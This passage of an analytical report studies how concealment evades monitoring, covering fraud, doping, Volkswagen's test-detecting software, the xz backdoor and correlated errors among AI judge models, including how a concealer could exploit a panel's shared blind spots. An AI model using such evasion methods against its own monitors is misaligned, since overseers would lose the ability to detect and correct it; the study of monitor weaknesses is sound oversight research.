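These reviews probably miss some displacement, because an evaluator has to decide in advance where to look. Someone who counts burglaries in the surrounding streets will not notice a burglar who has taken up fraud. But the same evaluator would also miss benefits that spread further than expected, so the true figure is not necessarily much higher.

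Customs inspections also seem to have worked much better across many countries than in the Philippines. In *Integrity for Hire*, Yang (2008) examined inspection programmes around the world between 1980 and 2000. By 2000, 50 developing countries had hired private firms to inspect imports before shipment. Import duty collections rose by 15% to 30% in the first five years after a programme began, and the extra revenue was 2.6 times the programme's cost.

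Countries chose when to start these programmes, so a wider reform could have caused the increase, but Yang found reasons to doubt this. Neither revenue from other taxes nor average tariffs changed noticeably when inspections began. The result held within periods when a country had the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. Importers also understated values and misclassified goods less often, as they should if inspections work.

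### What predicts large displacement

The Philippine programme covered less than half of the country's imports during the period Yang studied. Where figures are available, other programmes usually covered 80% to 90%. Yang uses this difference to explain how the two results can both be right, since importers could avoid inspection much more easily in the Philippines than in most other countries. The Philippine government extended the programme to nearly all imports in March 1992.

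Selective enforcement therefore strongly predicts displacement. In the model, raising the running cost of one method made the importer switch to the other, while raising the running costs of both by the same proportion made it smuggle less. Ecuador's notices were also selective, because they checked revenue much more thoroughly than costs. If an authority tightens only one of several controls that do the same job, it should expect some of the activity to move to whatever the other controls cover.

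Displacement also tends to be larger when the stakes are high, because the concealer can afford the fixed cost of a new method. The customs data support this, since products with high tariffs and large volumes shifted most to other channels. The size of the stakes may also explain much of the difference between smuggling and street crime. Someone who steals from an unlocked car because it happens to be there has little reason to learn another kind of crime if the car is locked, while an organised group with a steady income has both a reason to change methods and the money to do it. In Yang's example, when officers search more air passengers, a large drug-smuggling group can hide its drugs in shipping containers full of legal goods, which takes more preparation but may be cheaper per kilogram.

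Finally, displacement requires a close substitute for the monitored channel. For an Ecuadorian firm, reporting a false cost works nearly as well as hiding revenue, because each dollar of either reduces taxable profit by the same amount. Entering a false cost takes a few minutes, so even firms with little to gain could switch. By contrast, a city cannot move its traffic to a county without a pollution monitor. It can only clean the air for a day or interfere with the monitor, and both are harder to keep up.

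Premise 4 is therefore true of some concealers and false of others, and an observer can often judge which in advance. Before adding a monitor, an agency can list the other ways of doing the same thing, estimate what a switch would cost, and compare that with what the concealer stands to gain. This method can fail if the concealer knows of an alternative the agency has not thought of. These studies mostly cover a single change in monitoring, so they provide less evidence about what happens when each side keeps adapting for many years.

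Displacement can reveal the activity. The share of Philippine imports going to the zones nearly doubled soon after the government lowered the limit for small shipments, while the share from the comparison countries hardly changed. The national statistics office already had the shipment records that show this, but until Yang's study people had used them only to calculate total imports. A customs office that checked the same records every month might have noticed the shift within a year, without inspecting any more shipments. Even a crude count of what passes through the less watched channels can therefore shorten the delay, if the activity leaves some record there and somebody looks for sudden growth after each new control.

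## Arms races in accounting fraud and doping: whether better checks shortened the delay

Regulators and concealers often spend decades in an *arms race*, where better detection prompts better hiding, which prompts better detection. The concealment lag can shrink, hold steady or lengthen, depending on which side improves faster.

Suppose auditors take 12 months to detect a typical fraud. In each round they double the evidence they gather per month, and the fraudsters then learn to leave less evidence. If the fraudsters cut the evidence by half, the lag stays at 12 months. If they cut it by only a third, the lag falls to 9 months after one round and about 5 after three. If they cut it by two-thirds, the lag rises to 18 months after one round and about 40 after three. In every case, the auditors are eight times better at detecting the old kind of fraud after three rounds, so their success on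 old cases does little to show whether the lag is falling.

### How a firm hides insolvency

A firm is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. It can still stay open for years if its accounts look sound, because lenders and customers will keep supplying the cash it needs. Managers can hide the insolvency by overstating what the firm owns or leaving out some of what it owes. For example, if a bank records its loans at 100 and owes its depositors 90, its books show a surplus of 10. But if borrowers will repay only 80, the bank is 10 short.

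A hidden shortfall tends to grow, because the firm still owes interest or profits on money that no longer exists. If a fund manager loses $10 million of clients' money and keeps reporting returns of 10% a year, after 16 years the clients will believe they have $46 million.

Insolvency also gives owners a reason to gamble. Suppose the bank's owners can make a bet with equal chances of gaining 15 or losing 25, which loses 5 on average. The owners of a limited company can lose only what they put in, and here that is already gone. They end up with 5 if the bet succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they gain 2.5 on average. The depositors' expected loss rises from 10 to 17.5.

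It is therefore hard for a firm hiding insolvency to scale back its fraud. The factory in the earlier example could discharge less each day, but a firm with a growing shortfall needs more cash and more false entries every year. Unless a gamble pays off, the concealment ends when the cash runs out, even if no auditor notices. Better checks can end it sooner, but they are not the only limit on the delay.

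### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, reporting invented profits and paying departing investors with other investors' money. Its starting date is disputed, but it was running by 1992. That year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspected a Ponzi scheme at Avellino & Bienes, a firm that invested its clients' money with Madoff, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). The SEC then examined Madoff himself, but only briefly and to a limited extent. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general, H. David Kotz, saw "an excellent chance" that the SEC would have uncovered the fraud in 1992 if it had asked for records.

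The SEC examined Madoff's firms nine times between 1990 and December 2008, according to Kotz's (2009) Senate testimony. The Washington Times (2009) reports that over roughly the same period, the SEC received six substantive complaints that should have led it to ask whether he was trading at all. Examiners caught him in contradictions in 2004 and 2005, but they either disregarded these or simply asked him to explain them. Two teams were investigating him without knowing about each other until Madoff told one that he had already given the other the information it wanted.

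More examinations of this kind would probably not have helped, because they relied on records and explanations that Madoff supplied. One request to an independent record-keeper might have exposed the fraud. Insurance Journal (2009) reports that in May 2006 Madoff testified that he cleared his trades through the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of share ownership, and gave the SEC his account number. He thought it was "game over" and was astonished when the SEC did not follow up. The fraud lasted another two and a half years, until clients tried to withdraw more money than he had and he confessed.

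The scheme therefore ran for at least 16 years, but not all of that was concealment lag. If one of the early complaints gave the SEC good reason to raise an alarm, much of the delay was response lag. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff or his family had influenced the examinations, so poor investigation is the more likely explanation. Madoff did not have to keep finding better ways to hide the fraud, because the SEC repeated a check he had already passed. The examinations may even have prolonged the fraud, because he could tell prospective investors that the SEC had examined his firm and found nothing.

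### Lehman's quarter-ends

The investment bank Lehman Brothers changed its methods much more in response to scrutiny. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the court-appointed examiner of Lehman's bankruptcy, describes how the bank hid part of its borrowing. Banks often raise cash through *repos*, in which they hand over securities for cash and agree to reverse the exchange a few days later. A repo is in effect a loan, and accounts normally show it as one. In a version Lehman called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and used this larger margin to justify recording a sale.

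Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 94 and capital of 6. Its *leverage*, the ratio of assets to capital, is 16.7. Just before the quarter ends, it records securities worth 10 as sold and uses the cash to repay 10 of debt. It then reports assets of 90 and leverage of 15. About a week later, it borrows 10 again to take the securities back.

Lehman began using Repo 105 in about 2001, and in the summer of 2006 its internal limit on these transactions was $22 billion. In mid-2007, investors and analysts began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman's quarter-end use of Repo 105 reached $36.4 billion that August and $50.4 billion in May 2008, about twice the limit then in force. It reported leverage of 12.1 for that quarter, but without Repo 105 the figure would have been 13.9. An 8.3% fall in the value of Lehman's net assets would have wiped out its capital at the reported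 leverage, compared with a 7.2% fall at the higher figure.

Lehman hid more of its leverage partly because outsiders had begun to watch leverage more closely, and partly because many of its property loans had become hard to sell without heavy losses. Selling these loans at low prices could also have revealed that Lehman had overvalued the similar assets it kept.

Lehman used several of the responses available to the factory. It could not find a US law firm to approve the accounting, so it relied on an opinion under English law and passed its American securities through its London subsidiary, a form of displacement. Its managers also set rules requiring the firm to use Repo 105 throughout the quarter and keep the quarter-end amount below 120% of the average. Lehman did not follow these rules, but Valukas saw no reason for them except to keep the transactions "under the radar". The method depended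 on fixed reporting dates, much as lowering pollution on the days when a monitor runs depends on a fixed monitoring schedule.

Many people inside Lehman knew about the Repo 105 transactions, but the board, the rating agencies and government regulators did not. Martin Kelly, the firm's global financial controller, warned two successive chief financial officers that the transactions could damage its reputation. *not again* (2010), a blog post that quotes the examiner's report, recounts that on 12 June 2008 an employee, Matthew Lee, told the outside auditor, Ernst & Young, about $50 billion of these transactions. Ernst & Young met the board's audit committee the next day but did not pass on the warning. An internal Lehman summary records that the head of internal audit, the general counsel and the outside auditors all met Lee to discuss his concerns.

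Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, and the public learned about Repo 105 when Valukas reported in March 2010. That was about nine years after the practice began and a little over two years after the quarter ending in November 2007, one of the quarters whose accounts he considered materially misleading. He did not decide whether Repo 105 broke the accounting rule, but he found enough evidence to support legal claims over Lehman's failure to disclose it.

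Concealment at Madoff's firm and at Lehman outlasted years of checks and ended only after the money ran out. But investigators wrote long reports about these cases because the checks had failed, so the cases cannot show how long a typical fraud lasts.

### The typical detected fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. In only 11% of cases did the perpetrators make no attempt to conceal the fraud.

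The median delay fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 16, then 14, then 12 in 2022, and has stayed there since. The lag appears to have shrunk by a third. Over the same decade, the share of victim organisations that trained employees to recognise fraud rose from 52% to 67%, which may have helped.

Frauds by people who control the records stay hidden longer. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Frauds that falsified the financial statements lasted 24 months. Seniority may lengthen the delay because executives can override checks and fewer colleagues are willing to question them.

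Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the others came from customers and vendors. External audits first detected only about 3% of the frauds, although 83% of the victims had their financial statements externally audited. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found a similar pattern in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators were important in exposing fraud, while investors, auditors and the SEC did less than their roles would suggest. Access to information and monetary rewards made people more likely to come forward.

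ACFE's data give little support to the idea that having a few accomplices gets a fraud exposed quickly. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. Accomplices may still make exposure more likely, but this could be cancelled out if larger groups are also better at hiding, for example because the person who makes a payment and the person who approves it are both involved.

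### Do controls shorten fraud?

ACFE also compares organisations with and without each of 18 anti-fraud controls. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organisations that used surprise audits and 16 months in those that did not. The medians were 9 and 16 months for proactive monitoring of transaction data, and 12 and 15 months for external audits of the financial statements. The differences were largest for checks that actively look for fraud or arrive without notice, as the inspection games would predict.

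However, organisations choose their controls, and those that choose more of them differ in other ways. Among victims with at least 100 employees, 52% used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. Suppose surprise audits had no effect, but larger organisations detected every fraud after 9 months and smaller ones after 18. With 300 frauds at larger organisations and 100 at smaller ones, the average delay would be 9.8 months with surprise audits and 12.3 months without them, solely because of the difference in size.

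That is much smaller than ACFE's gap of eight months, but organisations with and without surprise audits differ in more than size. Those with surprise audits probably also have better records, more training and managers who take complaints seriously, and a simple comparison mixes the effects of these with the effect of the audits. ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" quicker detection. A more convincing test would introduce surprise audits at randomly chosen branches of a large company and compare how long frauds lasted at each branch.

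Data on detection delays include only the frauds that somebody caught, so the median delay can fall even when more frauds go undetected. Suppose there are 100 frauds, half of them crude and half skilful. Auditors catch all the crude ones after 12 months and half of the skilful ones after 36, so the median delay among detected frauds is 12 months. The auditors then adopt software that catches crude frauds after 6 months, but the skilful fraudsters learn to evade it and the auditors stop looking any further. The median falls to 6 months, while the number of undetected frauds doubles from 25 to 50.

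The bias can also hide an improvement in detection. If a new method uncovers old frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the median duration rises. A falling median is therefore weak evidence of better detection unless researchers also know what share of frauds is detected.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated this share from the sudden collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, when a scandal at its client Enron, an energy company, destroyed its reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists were also looking, as were investors betting against these companies' shares.

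Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The method requires two assumptions.

1. Before the collapse, fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed all the existing fraud at Andersen's former clients.

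If investigators then exposed fraud at 6% of the former clients and 2% of the other companies, the true rate at both would be 6%, and normal scrutiny would have caught a third of the fraud. The actual estimates of the share caught ranged from 29% (securities fraud that auditors exposed) to 52% (cases that led to SEC enforcement). Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

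They checked the first assumption with several measures of accounting manipulation and found no sign that Andersen's clients had manipulated their accounts more than other companies. The second assumption is unlikely to be exactly true. If some fraud stayed hidden even under the extra scrutiny, the true detection rate is lower than their estimate. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were engaged in alleged securities fraud that investigators later exposed. Dividing by the estimated detection rate of 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing it. Nearly all such cases settle out of court, so these are allegations rather than proven frauds.

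If the extra scrutiny had only exposed frauds a year or two before they would have come to light anyway, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer new revelations afterwards. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in 2004–2006, which suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This evidence is fairly weak, because two of the three measures for those years rest on only about 50 cases each.

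This is good evidence that more monitoring can defeat concealment, at least when the concealer does not expect it. Managers who began a fraud in 2000 could not have prepared for their auditor's collapse in 2001. Dyck and colleagues point out that a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly would be different, because managers would know about it in advance. The threefold difference therefore shows how much extra scrutiny can find in frauds designed for weaker scrutiny, but not how much it would find once fraudsters had adapted.

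Workplace theft and misconduct at large public companies are different populations, but if two-thirds of workplace frauds also went undetected, ACFE's 12 months would be typical only of the minority that were caught. Among frauds that are caught, the record fits a detection lag that shrank until about 2022 and has since held steady. No comparable series shows that the lag has shrunk for fraud by people who control the accounts, and the Madoff and Lehman cases show that such fraud can go undetected for many years despite frequent checks.

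### Doping

Athletes and testers have been through more distinct rounds. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. A synthetic version reached the market in the late 1980s, and some endurance athletes soon misused it. Sports authorities banned it around 1990, but they had no test for it. In 1997, cycling's governing body barred male riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. This limited the danger to their health, but riders could also use the threshold to judge how much EPO they could take without being barred.

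In 2000, laboratories introduced a urine test that could distinguish synthetic EPO from the natural hormone. Traces of the drug disappear within days, but the extra red cells it produces last for weeks. Some athletes responded by taking smaller doses, which are detectable for less time. Others switched to transfusions of their own blood, which the urine test could not detect.

The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005. He often cited his record of passed tests as proof that he was clean, although a 1999 sample contained traces of a banned steroid, which his team explained with a backdated prescription. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Reasoned Decision* (2012) concluded that he had doped for much of his career and disqualified his results from August 1998 onwards, which implies a lag of about 14 years. The agency relied heavily on sworn testimony from former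 teammates. Armstrong admitted doping in January 2013.

His supporters said he had taken 500 tests or more, while the agency's account suggests that it and the cycling federation ran fewer than 300. Even with only 200 tests, if each had an independent 5% chance of catching him, his chance of passing them all would have been about 1 in 28,500. But the tests shared the same weaknesses, so the later clean results added very little information, as with the factory that can always pass.

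With the *athlete biological passport*, which cycling adopted in 2008, testers look for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. They record each athlete's blood values over months and years, and flag values that are unlikely given that athlete's history. This resembles the change-detection methods described earlier, and it gives testers longer to notice doping, because changes in the blood outlast the drug.

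Athletes could still keep their doses small enough to stay within the passport's limits. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping* (2011), Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The total haemoglobin in their blood rose by about 10%, but the passport software flagged none of them. The trial was small and used an early version of the software, but it shows that a useful amount of doping could pass the statistical test. Athletes also had to avoid urine tests and informants.

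Zorzoli and Rossi reported for the cycling federation in *Implementation of the biological passport* (2010) that blood values in professional cycling had become less extreme. Such a decline could mean that fewer riders were doping or that dopers were taking less. Estimates of doping prevalence in athletics help to separate these explanations because they compare the whole distribution of blood values with those expected in clean and doped athletes.

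*Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Sottas et al., 2011) used this method to estimate an average prevalence of 14% in samples from 2001 to 2009. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes During the 2011 and 2013 World Championships* (Faiss et al., 2020) estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013. Faiss and colleagues had expected the passport to reduce doping, but the difference between the two championships could be due to chance. The earlier estimate covers a different mix of athletes, so it cannot establish a longer trend.

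The doping evidence therefore fits an arms race in which better tests reduced how much athletes could take but did not clearly reduce the share who doped. This probably made competition fairer and safer, since smaller doses give less advantage and carry less risk. But none of these studies measures the time from an athlete's first use to detection. If dopers stay in the sport and take doses small enough to pass the tests, that delay may have stayed the same or lengthened while the blood values improved.

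## Independent monitors and unexpected sensors

Lance Armstrong's drug tests shared weaknesses, so an athlete who could pass one could probably pass the rest. One objection to the argument is that an authority could instead use independent monitors, so that fooling one does not help to fool the others. Another is that a concealer can suppress only the traces it foresees, so a sensor it did not expect may expose it.

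### Five monitors and a blind spot

If monitor *i* catches a violation with probability *pᵢ*, and the monitors are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the monitors. Five monitors that each catch 30% of violations all miss the same one with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so together they catch 83%. Ten would catch 97%. The concealer has to get past every monitor, while the observer needs only one success, so even poor monitors can be powerful in combination. Each extra monitor may also demand another false record that agrees with all the others.

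Now suppose that 40% of violations fall in a *common blind spot*, meaning that every monitor misses them for the same reason. If each monitor still catches 30% of the other violations, five monitors catch 0.6 × 0.83, or 50% of the total. Ten catch 58%, and no number of them can catch more than 60%. A sixth monitor of the same kind raises the figure from 50% to 53%. If the sixth monitor instead works differently and catches 30% of violations both inside and outside the blind spot, the figure rises to 65%.

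Extra monitors also shorten the delay for violations outside the blind spot. If each monitor checks once a month, catching a violation takes an average of 3.3 monthly rounds of checks with one monitor and 1.2 with five. The agency's records will show this improvement but, like the data on workplace fraud, will leave out violations that nobody has caught.

The 40% figure also holds only if violators don't know what the monitors miss. A concealer who knows will commit only violations they miss, and the chance that five monitors catch one falls from 50% to zero. The objection from independence is therefore strong when monitors fail for different reasons, but weak when they fail for the same reason and the concealer can find out what it is.

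### Tax records that other people keep

Denmark provides good evidence that independent checks can work. Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid people, so anyone who understates a salary contradicts a record that somebody else filed. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Random selection matters because tax authorities usually audit people they already suspect, and those audits reveal little about everyone else.

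The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%, with almost nine-tenths of the evasion coming from the other 5% of income.

Some of this gap may come from differences between people, since the self-employed have more income that nobody else reports and may be more willing to cheat than employees. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The more likely explanation is that most Danes have little opportunity to cheat on their salaries.

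The experiment provides less evidence about income that never reached any record. If a builder takes cash from a householder, an auditor may find no trace of it, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income could be higher than 37%. An employer can also pay wages in cash and report nothing. The 0.3% figure covers only income that a third party reported, so it leaves out cases where the third party agreed not to report it.

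### When the monitor and the monitored collude

An employer and an employee could both gain by declaring only half of the employee's salary and sharing the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* models why this is difficult in large firms. A large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and any of the many employees who use them can show the government the true figures. If each employee has a 1% chance per year of doing so, a firm with 5 employees has a 5% chance of exposure each year, and a firm with 500 has a 99% chance.

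In ACFE's data, frauds with three or more perpetrators lasted as long as frauds with one, but that may not hold for a firm that falsifies its whole payroll. Fraudsters choose their accomplices, and presumably choose people they trust, whereas such a firm has to involve hundreds of people it hired for other reasons.

The same reasoning applies to inspectors who take bribes. If a factory would gain 50 from a hidden discharge and each inspector wants 20 to keep quiet, the factory can profitably bribe two inspectors but not three. Adding a third inspector therefore protects the river even though all three are corrupt. But if all three work for one company whose director can order them to say nothing, a single bribe of 20 may be enough. The protection depends on how many people would separately have to agree to the concealment.

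When a factory chooses its own inspector, the two can collude without a bribe, because an inspector who reports violations will lose the client. Adding a second inspector on the same terms does little, since both have the same reason to stay silent. It is better for somebody else to choose and pay the inspectors.

### Errors that AI models share

Monitors can also miss the same things without agreeing to. Researchers have measured this in detail for AI language models, because people increasingly use one model to judge another's output. People often use a panel of models, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

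*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The random baseline is somewhat low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. But agreement was greater between more accurate models, including models from different companies.

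They also simulated a labour market in which 20 models ranked job applicants and each employer interviewed the top quarter of its list. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interviews. When the employers used the models, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom one model undervalued could not rely on the others to correct the mistake.

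Shared errors make a panel of models much less useful than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated gauges in the section on noise, the nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human panels did better, with ten people equivalent to roughly four to six independent judges.

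Adding models did not help much in practice either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used questions from the same collection and found that a panel of 32 models was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on a similar measure.

Newer and better models still make many of the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Three such judges provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. This fits the finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025)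 that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 10 percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. A judge that shares a mistake with the model it is checking will approve the mistake, which can have the same effect as collusion without either model aiming to collude.

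These results are discouraging for majority votes, but less so for a panel that raises an alarm whenever a single judge objects. Kohli's models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the questions, yet all nine were wrong on only 5%. If the questions had been violations, the panel would have missed 5% of them, many more than independent judges would have missed but far fewer than any one model. The drawback is that the panel would also raise many false alarms, since all nine models were right on only 29% of the questions.

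A more varied panel also helps. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones that anyone can download, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and a smaller one was only 0.07. Adding the smaller models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The combined panel's majority vote was not the most accurate, however, because the smaller models are individually worse. Li, Yu and Li replaced at most two strong models that had very similar errors with weaker ones in a small panel, which made the panel's errors more diverse and slightly increased its accuracy.

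None of these studies included anyone trying to exploit the shared mistakes. If a concealer can test whether one model flags a violation, it also learns something about how the others would respond. A panel would therefore probably do worse against someone trying to fool it than the measured correlations suggest.

### Traces nobody thought to hide

Monitors with a common blind spot cover only some of the traces an activity leaves. If an activity leaves 20 traces and the concealer has a 90% chance of foreseeing and suppressing each one, the chance of suppressing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This is the best case for unexpected sensors, and it requires someone to notice whichever trace the concealer missed. If people look at only three of the traces, the concealer's chance of escaping notice rises to 73%.

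Satellite data revealed the difference in American air pollution between monitored and unmonitored days in roughly this way. Three other cases show what kind of trace concealers tend to miss and how long discovery can take.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that turned the full emissions controls on only during official tests. On the road, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists what the software used to recognise a test: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to steer.

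More laboratory tests would have produced more passing results. The United States already had two programmes for checking cars after sale, but neither revealed the problem. Manufacturers ran one, and the EPA ran the other, testing a few dozen vehicles a year.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesel vehicles, two of them Volkswagens. The researchers measured emissions on the road, where the driver has to turn the steering wheel. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates their analysis to 2014. According to a release from California's air regulator, CARB, titled *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the results led CARB and the EPA to investigate, and in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an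 explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of these cars in the United States since 2008. Detection therefore took about six years, and regulators took roughly another year to establish the cause.

Olympic authorities keep athletes' samples for up to ten years so that laboratories can retest them with methods that did not exist at the time of the Games. In May 2016, the International Olympic Committee announced that new tests on 454 samples from the 2008 Beijing Games had implicated 31 athletes. New tests on 265 samples from the 2012 London Games implicated another 23. These results came almost eight years after the Beijing Games and almost four years after the London Games.

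Many of the athletes these re-tests caught had taken older steroids. They could avoid a positive result in 2008 by stopping early enough, because laboratories then tested for substances that leave the body fairly soon. Chemists later identified breakdown products that stay in urine for weeks. Athletes who had timed their steroid use to pass the 2008 tests had no way to plan for the methods used in 2016.

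xz is a free file-compression program that many Linux systems include. In early 2024, somebody used it to distribute a *backdoor*, hidden code that could probably let an intruder take control of a computer through SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two compromised versions to late February and 9 March.

The author hid most of the code inside files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, where a volunteer reviewer would normally look. The code also stayed inactive when it detected some of the tools that programmers use to examine software.

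In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), a software engineer who says he is not a security researcher, describes finding the backdoor after he noticed that logins on his system were using a lot of processing power. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the compromised version of liblzma and 0.299 seconds without it. The extra half-second came mostly from the hidden code searching through tables in the computer's memory.

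He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first compromised release. Few systems had adopted either version by then, and those that had were mostly test editions, so he discovered the problem before most of the possible harm occurred. But the account that made the changes had been contributing to xz since about 2021, so if the plan began then, it had gone unnoticed for more than two years.

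### How far the three cases generalise

These cases are known because the hiding failed. No one can count the backdoors that slow logins too little to notice, and the xz backdoor probably came close to being one of them. If it had added a twentieth of a second instead of half a second, Freund might never have investigated. The cases prove that unexpected sensors can defeat a skilled concealer, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

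The Olympic re-tests have less of this problem, because laboratories start with samples that had not been flagged and count how many fail the new test. About 7% of the Beijing samples and 9% of the London samples led to an athlete being suspected of doping. The Olympic committee concentrated on athletes who might compete again in 2016, so these percentages don't estimate how common doping was at either Games. They do show that a sizeable number of dopers had passed the original tests, whereas the successes of Freund and the investigators who caught Volkswagen don't show whether many other programs or carmakers also escaped detection.

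A sensor also surprises people fully only once. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, shortly after the case became public, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to find software like Volkswagen's. Every carmaker then knew to expect them. Similarly, the next person to write a backdoor will presumably check whether it slows logins.

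The xz attacker had already tried to remove one trace of the backdoor. Freund explains that the first version caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that programmers use to find memory faults. The second version, released within about two weeks, included changes meant to prevent those errors, but it still slowed logins.

Once concealers know about a sensor, how useful it remains depends on what they must do to evade it. A programmer can speed up a backdoor without removing it, so timing logins will catch fewer backdoors in future. A road test is harder for a carmaker to evade because it measures the pollution itself in normal driving. Unless the car's software can recognise the testing equipment or the route, the simplest way to pass is to leave the emissions controls on. A direct measurement of the harm can therefore keep most of its value after everyone knows about it.

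Another difficulty is the lag, which was six years at Volkswagen and eight years for the Beijing samples. Those are long waits, even if the alternative was never finding out. Nobody can schedule an accidental discovery either. If an unexpected sensor has a 10% chance of exposing an activity in any given year, the average wait is ten years. If the point of no return is two years away, the chance of finding out in time is only 19%.

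The objection is weakest against a very capable concealer. In the example with 20 traces, a concealer that foresees each trace with a probability of 90% has a 12% chance of suppressing them all. A modest improvement in foresight, to 99%, raises that chance to 82%, so the concealer would probably escape exposure. The activity would then have to leave about 210 traces that people might notice, instead of 20, to bring the chance back down to 12%.

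This calculation probably overstates the concealer's advantage in one respect. A concealer may foresee a trace but be unable to remove it, and each extra precaution can leave another. Volkswagen's software was such a precaution, and it exposed the company by creating a difference between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Without it, the cars would have exceeded emissions limits in both places and attracted attention much sooner, so the software still delayed detection by years.

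### Secrecy, random timing and archives

Authorities can make their own sensors harder to foresee instead of waiting for lucky accidents. The easiest way is to keep some of them secret.

Suppose an agency can watch 2 of the 20 traces and a concealer can suppress 10. If the agency publishes its choice, the concealer suppresses those two and escapes every time. If the agency chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, the concealer has to guess, and the chance that both watched traces are among the 10 it suppresses is (10/20) × (9/19), or about 24%. The agency therefore catches the concealer about 76% of the time with the same equipment. To be certain of escaping, the concealer would have to suppress all 20 traces.

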